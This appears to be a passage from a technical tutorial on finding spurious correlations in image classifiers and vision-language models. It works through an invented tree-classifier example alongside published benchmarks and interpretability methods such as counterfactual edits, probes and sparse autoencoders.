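In *Relative Feature Importance*, König, Molnar and colleagues (2020) measure how much a model's error increases when they replace a feature with random values that preserve its relationship to a set of other features, which the analyst chooses. They proved that the error increases only if the feature is associated in the data with the label or the remaining features, given the chosen set, and the model's output depends on the feature when all other inputs stay the same. An increase of zero is ambiguous because either condition could have failed.

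We can apply this to the "trunk or leaves" classifier on Set A. If we assign trunks at random while preserving their relationship to leaves, no leafless photograph receives one, the classifier's answers don't change, and the trunk's importance is zero. If we ignore leaves and assign trunks at random to 40% of all the photographs, 2,000 of the 5,000 non-trees receive one and the classifier labels them trees. The error rate rises from 0% to 20%. The comparison that held leaves fixed could not detect that the classifier relied on trunks.

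Testing those 2,000 cases on a model that takes a table of features only means changing a column of numbers, but testing them on an image network requires pictures of trunks without leaves. *OCCAM* (2026) produces comparable test cases by removing one concept at a time from a photograph, and records how the classifier's scores change. The older Causal Concept Effect also measures how the output changes when a single concept changes.

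## Showing the network one feature without the other

The invented Set A contains no trunks without leaves, but an investigator can still show one to a classifier trained on it. The picture could be a photograph of a bare oak, or one of a leafy oak with the leaves edited out. An unedited photograph has no editing faults, but it also differs from the summer photographs in light, sky and season. If the edit is good, an edited photograph differs from its original only in the missing leaves and what replaces them.

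### A bird feeder without a bird

For *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched the web for photographs that show a suspect feature without the object it usually accompanies. A bird feeder is visible in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird photographs, and part of one in another 15%. The team found that ImageNet classifiers label a feeder with no bird "hummingbird", even when bees are sitting on it and "bee" is also an ImageNet class. The classifiers also label graffiti without a train "freight car" and eucalyptus without an animal "koala".

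To find candidate features, the team used a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small changes designed to mislead it. For each class, they measured how much each of the 2,048 units in its last hidden layer added to the class score, then found the combinations of units whose contributions varied most across the training photographs. They started from a plain grey image and changed it to strengthen one combination at a time. If the resulting image showed a feeder but no bird, and the network classified the image as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder was a strong candidate. One person checked ten combinations per class, which took about 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. After a second person reviewed the choices, 322 features in 230 classes remained.

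The team then ranked the 9 million photographs in the OpenImages collection by how strongly each activated a candidate combination. They checked the top 625 that the network had assigned to the class, and kept those without the object that three other classifiers also assigned to the class. This left 77 photographs for hummingbirds, many of them showing red flowers, and 179 for freight cars.

These photographs show that the failure happens, but they can't be used to measure how often, because the team chose them for having fooled four classifiers. Spurious ImageNet, the dataset the team built for testing other models, has the same problem. It contains 75 photographs for each of 100 features, and every photograph fooled at least two of the four classifiers.

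Neuhaus and colleagues therefore reported the area under the curve (AUC) instead, which here is the probability that a classifier gives a higher class score to a real photograph of the class than to a photograph showing only the spurious feature. A perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, averaged 0.803 when trained on ImageNet alone, so it ranked about one pair in five incorrectly. A version trained first on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection in which bird feeders have their own category, scored 0.910. Training on two billion captioned web images gave no further advantage, and the better of two such models scored 0.912.

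Photographs of hedges can show a tree classifier leaves without a trunk. If the network labels hedges "tree", leaves are enough to produce that label, but they may not be necessary, because a network that accepts either a trunk or leaves would make the same mistake. To distinguish the two rules, an investigator also needs photographs of bare trees, which a network relying only on leaves would fail to label "tree".

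Real photographs of bare trees often include snow, low sun or a grey sky, and the network might be reacting to those. An evergreen oak photographed next to a bare oak on the same January day is a useful comparison. If the network accepts the evergreen but rejects the bare oak, the weather does not explain the rejection.

### Finding the errors of vision-language models

Most people outside the company that built a large vision-language model can't inspect its training images, so they can't count what appears together in them. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) worked backwards from a model's mistakes instead. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures wrong. The team then used GPT-4o to pick out the errors that a spurious correlation might explain. It picked out 1,717, and human annotators accepted 194 of them.

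The researchers tested each of the 194 suspected correlations with generated pictures. For example, if a model saw a person with an umbrella on a sunny day and answered that it was raining, they would generate ten sunny scenes with an umbrella and ten without, so the right answer was always "sunny". They kept a case only if the suspect feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. The 124 cases that passed form the SpuriVerse benchmark.

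In 41 of the 124 cases (33.1%), the cause was an object that usually appears with something else. For example, a model classifies a person walking with ski poles as skiing. In 37.1% of cases, the cause was the model focusing on whatever was most prominent in the picture.

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models. The table gives the accuracy of six on the original photographs, the generated pictures that contain the misleading feature, and ordinary questions from the same sources.

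| Model | Original photographs | Generated pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models did worse than guessing on the original photographs, but the questions came from GPT-4o's errors, and models often make the same mistakes. The generated pictures are a fairer test, though the 30-point filter also selected for difficulty. On those pictures, the best model still scored about 30 points lower than on ordinary questions.

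Telling GPT-4o to watch for spurious features raised its accuracy on the original photographs from 16.1% to 41.9%, while asking it to reason step by step raised it only to 25.0%. Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated pictures for some of the correlations and tested it on photographs for the others. Its accuracy on these photographs rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%.

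Yang and colleagues think the model learned to use the whole scene, and that its ordinary accuracy fell because models normally depend on shortcuts. But the obvious answer was wrong in every training picture, so the model may partly have learned to avoid obvious answers. This would also improve its accuracy on unseen spurious correlations and lower it on ordinary questions.

### Asking about companions that aren't there

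A photograph of a table without a chair can test a vision-language model just as a bare oak tests a tree classifier. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark this way from COCO photographs. For each photograph they chose an object that was present, an unrelated object that was absent, and the absent object that most often appears with the objects in view. For a baseball scene they chose a bat, a statue and a baseball cap. They then asked the model whether each object was in the picture.

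The models were good at recognising what was present and at ruling out unrelated objects. They scored 8.4 to 38.4 percentage points lower at ruling out an absent object that usually appears with the one shown than they averaged on the other two questions. On objects from COCO's own annotations, Qwen2-VL-7B did best with 86.8%, and LLaVA-1.5-7B did worst with 54.6%.

The models did even worse when the question implied that the missing object was present, for example by asking what logo appears on the batter's cap. Qwen2-VL-7B rejected the false assumption 59.3% of the time and Molmo-7B only 29.1%. Asking a model "What colour are the leaves?" about a bare oak therefore tests both its reliance on co-occurrence and its tendency to accept what a question implies. Asking "Are there leaves in this picture?" better isolates its reliance on co-occurrence.

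One weakness of the comparison is that some answers marked wrong could be right, because a baseball photograph is more likely to contain an unlabelled baseball cap than an unlabelled statue. Khayatan and colleagues reduced this risk by checking every object with a detector and, in doubtful cases, with a vision-language model.

*NoLan* (2026) examined where such errors arise in LLaVA-1.5, which passes the output of a vision encoder to a language model. In pictures where the full model wrongly reported an object, the encoder alone could still detect with high accuracy whether the object was there. In these cases, the language model seems to override information it received from the encoder.

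### The Causal Concept Effect

Found photographs never hold everything else fixed. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined what an ideal edit would measure. If f is the classifier's output for a class and C is a concept that can be present (1) or absent (0), then

CaCE = E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)]

where E is the average over images. To calculate it, an investigator makes two versions of every image, one with the concept and one without, leaves everything else alone, and averages the difference between the two outputs.

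For the leaf rule, the effect of leaves is 1 and the effect of the trunk is 0 on any set of photographs. For the "trunk or leaves" rule on Set A, the effect of leaves is 0.6, because the rule outputs "tree" for every image when leaves are added, but only for the 4,000 images with a trunk when leaves are removed. The effect of the trunk is 0.5, all of it from the 5,000 non-trees, where the investigator has to paint a trunk into a car park or a street.

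Goyal and colleagues demonstrated the need for their measure with pictures of a single coloured bar. The network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training images, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The team could redraw any bar in the other colour and so measure the effect of colour exactly. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour, and the effect was zero.

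Goyal and colleagues compared this with TCAV, a method that finds a direction in the network's internal activity corresponding to a concept, then measures how often a small step in that direction would raise the class score. For the same network, TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible. They suggest that the strong correlation between colour and class made this score misleading.

They also varied how closely colour matched the class. The fourth column of this table gives the difference in average output between red and green bars, without any redrawing.

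| Horizontal bars that are red | Vertical bars that are red | True effect of colour | Plain difference | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When 99% of the bars matched, the network relied heavily on colour, and TCAV gave a score of 1.00, the same as for a network that ignored colour. Confounding makes the plain difference misleading, as it does the comparison of Set B's photographs with and without a trunk.

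The results also fit what theory predicts about exceptions. The network learned orientation alone in the first experiment, where one bar in ten contradicted the colour, but not when only one in a hundred did.

### Removing objects from photographs

Removing a person from a photograph takes more work than redrawing a bar. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, did this on a large scale with a method called SPIRE. COCO's annotations mark which pixels belong to each object, so the team could cover any object with a grey box while taking care not to hide the object the network was supposed to find.

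One ResNet-18 was trained to detect tennis rackets. When grey boxes covered the people in photographs that contained both a person and a racket, the network's answer changed 63% of the time, although the racket was still in view. In unedited photographs, the network detected 86.6% of rackets shown with people and 41.2% of those shown without. Grey boxes look unnatural, and rackets photographed without people might be harder to see for some other reason, but neither problem would explain both results.

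The team repeated the test for every pair of objects that appeared together in at least 25 training photographs, about 2,700 pairs in all. In 29 pairs, covering one object changed the answer about the other at least 40% of the time. The table shows some of these pairs.

| Object to detect | Object covered | Photographs with the covered object | The same, among photographs with the object to detect |
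|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis racket | person | 54% | 99% |
| Fork | dining table | 10% | 76% |
| Frisbee | dog | 4% | 24% |
| Toothbrush | person | 54% | 54% |
| Tie | cat | 4% | 1% |

Covering the people in images changed the network's answer about toothbrushes, even though toothbrushes are no more likely than other objects to appear with people. Ranking pairs by co-occurrence would not have identified this one. Ties and cats appear together less often than expected by chance, and the network had learned to treat a cat as evidence against a tie.

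Even when two objects often appear together, a network may not rely on one to recognize the other. Plumb and colleagues built training sets for 13 pairs of objects, controlling how strongly the two were correlated. For five of the pairs, the network lost little or no accuracy on balanced photographs even when the correlation was almost perfect. Co-occurrence counts can therefore suggest which pairs to test, but the tests are still necessary, and a pair with unremarkable counts may also deserve one.

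Plumb and colleagues also show that a saliency map, which highlights the pixels to which the output is most sensitive, can mislead. In the map for one photograph, the person appeared not to matter to the network's detection of a racket. But the network no longer detected the racket when the team removed the person, and it still detected one when they removed only the racket.

More recently, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) used similar edits to test vision-language models in *ReactBench*. They took pairs of objects that usually appear together, erased one, and asked models about it. One picture shows a skateboard without wheels on a carpet. The erasure part of the benchmark has 1,595 images and about 19,000 questions.

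Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct scored highest in the main test, with 64.5% correct, while the newer Qwen3.5-27B scored only 48.0%. Step-by-step reasoning raised the score of Qwen3.5-9B from 43.2% to 47.4% but lowered that of Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct to 58.9%.

Zhou and colleagues had a language model sort the errors made during step-by-step reasoning. In 34.8% of the errors, the model that made them had inferred the missing object from the scene, in 33.2% from an activity, and in 26.9% from another part of the same thing, as with the skateboard and its wheels. This last kind is the most similar to the example of trunks and leaves.

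The overall scores reflect both co-occurrence and the wording of the question. Accuracy averaged 57.8% across the models for direct questions, but fell to 31.6% when the question offered the missing object alongside an absurd alternative, such as "wheels or chicken wings". It rose to 69.3% when the question reminded the model what is normally there, although the team had expected the reminder to mislead. As with the logo on the cap, a direct question better tests what a model sees. Both 2026 benchmarks tested only models with downloadable weights, so they don't show how the leading closed models behave.

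Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-HalBench*, tested two closed models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. They replaced an object with one that seldom appears in such a scene, then asked about a neighbouring object that they had not replaced. Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised the neighbour in 81.9% of the original pictures and 73.8% of the edited ones, and GPT-4o in 79.1% and 75.5%. Drops this small could partly come from damage to the neighbour during editing. Replacing the object with a different common companion would help to separate this damage from the effect of losing a familiar companion, since the edit would be just as large but the neighbour would still appear with something it is often seen with.

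### Erasing the leaves, the trunk and the sky

An investigator can run the same kind of test on the tree classifier, using one photograph of a whole oak and four edited copies. The first copy is missing the leaves, the second the trunk, the third a piece of sky as large as the leaves, and the fourth both the leaves and the trunk. The table gives invented scores for two classifiers.

| Photograph | Classifier 1 (invented) | Classifier 2 (invented) |
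|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Leaves erased | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| Trunk erased | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Equal-sized sky erased | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Leaves and trunk erased | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Classifier 1 relies on leaves. Erasing them lowers its score by 0.75, while erasing the same amount of sky lowers it by only 0.01. Without the sky comparison, the investigator couldn't tell whether the network needs leaves or does badly on any picture with a large hole in it.

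Erasing the trunk lowers the score by 0.02, about as much as erasing the sky. Such small differences can be deceptive when the network is already very confident, because probabilities are compressed near 1. Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), avoid this compression. On that scale, erasing the leaves lowers the score by 4.7, erasing the trunk by 0.5 and erasing the sky by 0.3. The trunk still looks unimportant, but it is much smaller than the crown, so it should have its own control, a piece of sky the size of the trunk. The investigator would also need to repeat the edits on many photographs, because one oak may be unusual.

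Classifier 2 can use either the leaves or the trunk, so its score hardly changes when one is erased but collapses when both are. Someone who erased only one feature at a time might wrongly conclude that the classifier uses neither and start looking for a watermark.

The difference between the two classifiers shows up in a simple sum, the effect of erasing both features minus the effects of erasing each alone:

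Classifier 1: 0.77 − 0.75 − 0.02 = 0.00

Classifier 2: 0.89 − 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.86

A result near zero means the two features act separately. A large positive result means each can stand in for the other. A classifier that needs both features at once would give a large negative result, because erasing either one alone would make its score drop sharply.

A low score after the double erasure isn't a fault, because the picture no longer shows a tree. This test only identifies what the classifier uses. The row with just the leaves erased shows whether a classifier will fail in winter, and Classifier 2 does well there.

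SPIRE has this blind spot because it removes one kind of object at a time. Plumb and colleagues suggest removing two at once as future work, but the number of combinations makes this difficult. Ten candidate features make 45 pairs and 1,023 possible erasures in all, and each erasure needs a control of the same size. A sensible order is to erase each feature alone, then erase together those that the counts show are near-substitutes, such as leaves and trunks in Set A.

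### Dropping patches instead of painting over them

Covering an object with a grey box hides the object but also adds the box to the image, and the network may react to the box. Researchers call this missingness bias. A vision transformer can avoid it because it cuts an image into square patches and can process them with some left out, so nothing has to replace the missing patches.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues built a test on this property in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025). Their transformers divide each image into 196 patches. The researchers drop one patch at a time and record how much the network's confidence in the right class falls. They divide the largest fall from a patch outside the object's bounding box by the largest fall from a patch inside it. A result above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box.

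They applied this to three transformers with the same architecture but different training. On about 26,000 ImageNet photographs that all three classified correctly, the average was 0.64 for the network trained on labels in the usual way, 0.68 for the one pre-trained to reconstruct missing parts of images, and 0.35 for DINO, which was pre-trained without labels by having one copy of the network learn from another. The classes with the highest averages included ping-pong balls, ice-hockey pucks and space bars, which are often tiny in the picture. In some other photographs, the influential patches lay on a watermark.

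A high ratio can also come from a badly drawn box. Kang and colleagues found images of rapeseed in which the box covers only a few plants and leaves out the rest of the field. They therefore treat the ratio as a measure of how much the network relies on things outside the box, whether or not that reliance is spurious.

The test would miss the tree classifier's fault for two reasons. First, the leaves are inside the tree's bounding box, so the test would count reliance on them as reliance on the tree. Outlining the leaves alone would solve that. Second, the method drops only one patch at a time. If leaves fill 80 patches, a network that relies only on leaves still has 79 of them after each removal, and its confidence may barely change. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that single removals leave out interactions between patches. For the oak, the investigator should drop all the leaf patches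 at once, then all the trunk patches, then both, and compare each result with the effect of dropping the same number of sky patches.

### When the edit is at fault

Even careful erasing can leave information behind. If an editor fills exactly the crown's pixels with grey, the grey shape keeps the outline of an oak, and a network that recognises outlines may still label the image "tree". Neuhaus and colleagues make this objection to tight masks. They also point out that a box large enough to hide the outline can hide much of the rest of the picture, possibly including most of an oak's trunk.

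Inpainting, in which a model fills the hole with plausible content, avoids both the grey and the outline. Xu and colleagues used it to replace objects, discarded poor results by hand, and checked the edited regions with CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a phrase. The average score for the original object fell from 26.5 to 22.4, and the score for its replacement rose from 20.6 to 27.5. This confirms that the new object is recognisable, but not that the surroundings are unchanged.

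An inpainting model trained mostly on images of trunks with leaves may fill the hole above a trunk with more leaves. The investigator would then record no change in the network's score and wrongly conclude that the network does not rely on leaves.

Goyal and colleagues addressed the same problem for concepts that can't be cut out of an image, such as whether a doctor in a photograph is a man or a woman. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it, and gave it the concept as a separate input. Changing this input while keeping the code fixed should change only the concept. But the autoencoder learns from the classifier's own training images, so it may also learn which concepts appear together in them. For example, it could add cars to an image when the input is changed to add a bicycle.

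The method has two versions. One generates both pictures in a pair from a random code, and the other takes a real picture and generates only the altered copy. The table compares each version's estimate with the true effect in cases where the researchers controlled how the images were made. In the last two rows, the network distinguishes bathrooms from showers, and the concept is an object pasted into the scene.

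| Images and how often the concept appears in each class | True effect | Both pictures generated | One real picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Bars, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Rooms, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Rooms, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Generating both pictures worked well, but starting from a real picture often gave estimates about half the true value, and in one case missed nearly all of a substantial effect. This is inconvenient because investigators usually want to know about real photographs.

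When the true effect is unknown, Goyal and colleagues recommend two checks. The class itself should have a large effect when treated as a concept, and a meaningless label assigned at random should have none. Their autoencoder passed both on coloured digits. Failing either check would be a bad sign, but passing both isn't enough for Set A, because an autoencoder trained on it could draw convincing trees and ignore a random label without having learned what a trunk looks like in winter. It also helps to count how many generated pictures still show a trunk after the leaves are removed. A generator trained on a broader collection that includes winter photographs would be better. Intervening on the network's internal activations avoids generating pictures altogether.

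The remaining difficulty is that some concepts can't change alone, although the definition of the Causal Concept Effect assumes they can. Goyal and colleagues note that this assumption fails when, for instance, two concepts exclude each other. In Set A's 1,000 canopy photographs, erasing the leaves erases the whole visible tree. The classifier should then give a low score, so these photographs can't be used to test whether it can recognise a tree without its leaves.

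Whole trees have a similar problem. An oak that loses its leaves in autumn still has branches and twigs, which the leaves had partly hidden. If an editor deletes the crown and fills the space with sky, the result looks more like a post than a winter oak. Classifier 1's score of 0.22 might therefore reflect the missing branches rather than the missing leaves. Testing it on photographs of real bare oaks would show which. If it rejects those as well, the result of the edit stands, but if it accepts them, the edit also removed something other than leaves that the classifier relies on.

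## Reading and altering features inside the network

An investigator can also change the network's activations, the numbers its units produce while processing an image, instead of editing the image itself. This avoids the grey boxes and badly filled holes that editing can leave. But the investigator first has to find which activations represent trunks and which represent leaves. The usual methods learn this from labelled pictures, so if trunks and leaves often appear together in those pictures, the methods may also fail to separate them.

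### Finding a direction for "trunk"

The simplest tool is the linear probe, which Hermann and Lampinen used to compare colour and shape. A probe fitted to pictures with and without trunks gives each unit in a layer a weight, so that the weighted sum of the activations is high when a trunk is visible. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, called a concept activation vector. Subtracting the average activations for pictures without a trunk from the average for pictures with one gives such a direction with less computation.

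Suppose a layer of the tree classifier carries two separate signals. One rises from 0 to 1 when a trunk is visible, and the other rises from 0 to 3 when leaves are (both strengths are invented). In Set A, photographs with a trunk average 1 on the trunk signal and 3 on the leaf signal. Those without a trunk average 0 and 0.5, because 1,000 of the 6,000 are canopies. Subtracting gives a weight of 1 for the trunk signal and 2.5 for the leaf signal. If we place the threshold halfway between the two groups' average scores, at about 4.9, the results are:

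| Photograph | From trunk | From leaves | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tree | 1 | 7.5 | 8.5 | trunk |
| Canopy | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | trunk |
| Bare tree | 1 | 0 | 1 | no trunk |
| Neither feature | 0 | 0 | 0 | no trunk |

This "trunk" direction correctly classifies 90% of Set A but misclassifies every photograph that shows only a trunk or only leaves. An investigator should therefore test any probe on each of these two kinds of photograph and report its accuracy on each.

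Logistic regression would do better than subtraction here, because it can learn from the canopies that leaves don't imply a trunk. Another remedy is whitening, which rescales the activations to make them uncorrelated, with equal variance. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) studies whitening on Waterbirds and CelebA. In the invented example, subtracting the averages after whitening recovers the trunk signal exactly, but only because Set A contains canopies.

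No such remedy can separate "leaves" from "tree" in Set A, because a leaf probe and a tree probe would be trained on the same labels and end up identical. Wentworth's warning about names also applies to these directions.

Training the trunk probe only on Set A's 5,000 trees removes the presence of leaves as a clue, because they all have leaves. But photographers usually stand further back to fit in a whole tree, so the probe might use the ground or the smaller area of leaves instead.

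*Probing the Probes* measured how well a probe can detect an object from such cues. For each of 148 kinds of object, it trained a probe on a ResNet-50, using 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. It then collected pictures that a probe had wrongly labelled as containing the object, and trained a second probe to detect those. The second probe never saw the object during training, yet it averaged 74% accuracy at detecting it, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe. Some of the false positives may have contained lookalikes, such as a truck in place of a car, so backgrounds alone may not explain the 74%. Replacing the backgrounds of the test pictures gave more direct evidence, reducing the ordinary probes' accuracy from 83% to 55%, where guessing would score 50%.

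If outlines of the object are available, a probe can learn to respond only inside them. In the same study, such a probe scored just 63% on ordinary pictures but still scored 59% when the backgrounds changed. Outlines don't fully solve the problem, because a network can carry information between parts of an image. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) averaged activations over the object's own pixels and found that, after training with a 0.95 correlation, a probe could predict the background from a few components of that average. The activations over a trunk could likewise carry information about the leaves above it.

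An investigator can also look for a single unit that represents trunks. Each unit in a convolutional network produces a coarse map of where it responds. The investigator enlarges the map, keeps its strongest parts and compares them with outlines of trunks. The usual score, intersection over union (IoU), divides the area the two share by the total area they cover. A unit that responds to trunks only when there are leaves above them could score perfectly on Set A but would not respond to a bare oak.

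### When a network learns one concept for two

A concept bottleneck model is designed to predict a list of named concepts first, such as "trunk" and "leaves", and then predict the class from that list. People can inspect and correct the list, but this helps only if the "trunk" output depends on trunks.

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, used artificial pictures of three-dimensional shapes to test how correlations in training data affect a network. Each full dataset had 10,000 pictures, each containing two to four shapes, and they trained a ResNet-18 to identify which of six kinds of shape were present. They varied how strongly two kinds, the torus (a ring) and the icosphere (a ball with flat faces), were correlated in the training pictures, then tested the network on pictures where the two were uncorrelated.

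Accuracy on the torus stayed high throughout, but accuracy on the icosphere fell once the correlation reached about 0.9, and at weaker correlations when there was less training data. The table shows results for several pairs that always appeared together in training.

| Pair | Accuracy on the first | Accuracy on the second |
|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| Cone and cube | 99.8% | 45.1% |
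| Torus and sphere | 99.3% | 43.3% |
| Torus and cone | 77.5% | 67.2% |
| Sphere and cube | 78.4% | 66.1% |

The scores below 50% are consistent with the network using one shape to predict the other. If equal numbers of test pictures contained two, three and four different shapes, chosen at random, a network that predicted an icosphere whenever it detected a torus would be right about 44% of the time. For other pairs, the network seems to have learned a mixture of both shapes.

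When the cube always appeared with a cone, accuracy also fell on cylinders, to 80.7%, although cylinders weren't correlated with either shape. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that cubes and cylinders normally share visual features, which the network didn't learn when it could use cones to predict cubes. Training a separate network for each concept mostly prevented this. Giving more weight to pictures with only one of the correlated pair also helped, raising accuracy on icospheres from 71.9% to 80.6% at a correlation of 0.94.

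Ordinary test pictures can hide the fault. The network trained on half the data at a correlation of 0.89 looked accurate on test pictures with the same correlation, but when the icosphere was removed from the pictures, the network often still detected one.

Results on real photographs were less clear. A model trained on birds still confidently predicted concepts describing a bird's bill after the researchers erased the bill, and it did so for two of the three bill concepts even after they erased the whole head. On traffic signs, they could compare accuracy for only 18 of 903 pairs of concepts, because the other pairs lacked the necessary combinations of images. In Set A, the correlation between trunks and leaves is 0.82, which is below the level at which the icosphere failed with full data. However, the photographs include no bare trunks on which to test the "trunk" output.

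### Correcting the concept labels

The concept labels themselves can be wrong because of the surroundings. Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, give the example of a photograph of a pelagic cormorant, a dark seabird. Someone marked its back as definitely green, apparently because of the colour of the picture and the reflections. Their causal graph for such cases is

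class → true concepts → image

true concepts → recorded concepts

hidden influence → image, recorded concepts

with another arrow from the class directly to the image, for anything that the concepts leave out. The hidden influence, such as the lighting, creates a link between the image and the recorded concepts that has nothing to do with the bird.

A technique from economics called instrumental variables removes this link. It needs a variable that is related to the true concepts but independent of the hidden influence, in this case the class label. The method first replaces each picture's recorded concepts with the average for its class. A network then learns to predict those averages from the image, and another model predicts the class from the network's output. For the cormorant, this lowered the score for a green back from 1.0 to 0.11, close to the species average of 0.12.

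On a collection of pictures of 200 bird species, the correction raised the share of pictures for which the right species was among the model's top five guesses from 39.5% to 49.3%. This is weaker evidence for better explanations than it seems, because a list of 312 class averages nearly identifies the species, so training on it gives the network direct information about the species. Bahadori and Heckerman also ranked the concepts by how much they explained, removed the lowest-ranked ones and retrained the final model. The corrected version lost a smaller share of its starting accuracy than the uncorrected one.

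The correction would make the tree example worse. Set A has only two classes, so every tree would receive 0.8 for "trunk" and 1 for "leaves", and every non-tree would receive 0 for both. A canopy and a whole oak would then have the same concept labels, and the network could no longer learn to tell trunks from leaves. The method also assumes that the hidden influence is independent of the class. That assumption fails if, for example, the trees were photographed in summer and the non-trees year-round.

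### Pulling correlated directions apart

If two directions overlap because their concepts co-occur, one could force them to be perpendicular. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) does this for the 40 labelled attributes in CelebA by adding a penalty that grows with the overlap between directions. A second term keeps each direction close to its own concept.

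The correction was tested by adding the "necktie" direction to a face's representation in an image generator. The original direction added a necktie but also a moustache and glasses, which often accompany neckties in CelebA. The corrected direction added the necktie and changed the rest of the image much less.

In another experiment, researchers printed a timestamp on 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a network would use it as a shortcut. A white box often appeared with the timestamp. Subtracting the original timestamp direction from the activations made the network slightly better on pictures with a timestamp, but its accuracy on clean pictures fell sharply. When they subtracted the corrected direction instead, the network did well on both kinds of picture.

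Perpendicular directions can still be wrong. In the two-signal example, subtracting averages on Set A gives a trunk direction and a leaf direction with a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical. If we turn both by equal amounts until they are perpendicular, the trunk direction still responds more to leaves (1.3) than to a trunk (0.9). Many perpendicular pairs satisfy the penalty, including wrong ones like this. Some networks may also represent two related features along overlapping directions, and forcing those directions apart would distort both.

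### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which *ConceptScope* uses to list features, don't need concept labels because the investigator names their units afterwards by looking at the pictures that activate them. But co-occurrence still affects what the units represent.

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an autoencoder with a single unit on artificial activations containing two features. When the features were independent, the unit learned only the more common one. When the second feature appeared only alongside the first, the unit mixed in some of the second, because the mixture gave a smaller average error. Penalising activity more heavily didn't help in this case, because the mixture didn't make the unit fire more often.

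In Set A, trunks appear only with leaves. If both signals had strength 1, the single direction with the smallest reconstruction error would have a weight of 0.75 on leaves and 0.66 on trunks. An investigator would see this direction respond to every tree and might call it "leaves".

Adding a second unit can cause a different fault, called absorption. The leaf unit stops firing whenever a trunk is visible, and the other unit represents the trunk and leaves together. This reduces total activity because one unit fires instead of two. In Set A, the "leaf" unit would fire only for the 1,000 canopies. Switching it off would not change the network's output for a whole oak, even if the network recognises oaks entirely by their leaves.

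Chanin and colleagues found mixing in autoencoders trained on two language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. For Gemma, they tried widths from 128 to 65,536 units. The wider autoencoders had less mixing, but all of them had some. Absorption tends to get worse with width, so choosing a size means balancing the two problems.

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, argue that the cause is how often features appear together, not their correlation. Their simplest model has three concepts and only two units, both of which may be active at once. Giving leaves a unit of their own is then worse than sharing it with trunks whenever

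P(trunk and leaves) > P(leaves without trunk)

The comparison is 40% with 10% in Set A, which favors the shared unit, and 39% with 11% in Set B. Adding bare trees does little because they don't appear in the inequality. More canopies or hedges would help, as would a wider autoencoder. The proof relies on strong simplifications, including that concepts are perpendicular and that there are too few units, so the threshold won't hold exactly for real networks.

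Those results come from theory, artificial data and language models. In image models, autoencoders often find recognisable parts. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) recovered anatomical structures from ecological photographs without using part labels. But *BlueGlass* (2025) found a unit in an object detector that responded to hands. This unit was often active when the detector reported a knife or phone, even in pictures where the knife or phone was absent or unclear.

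*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite problem in the image network DINOv2, where one concept is split between several units. Standard autoencoders process each patch of an image separately, so a unit for grass may miss patches in the middle of a lawn. The paper's version encourages neighbouring patches to use the same units, and it recovered known concepts better in 288 of 300 artificial settings. For the tree classifier, this could produce a more complete trunk unit, but it might also make that unit respond to the neighbouring leaves, so the test on bare trees and canopies is needed here as well.

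### Switching units off

A probe can recover features that the network ignores, so finding a trunk direction doesn't show that the network uses it. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* found that some concepts are often active with a class but have little influence on it.

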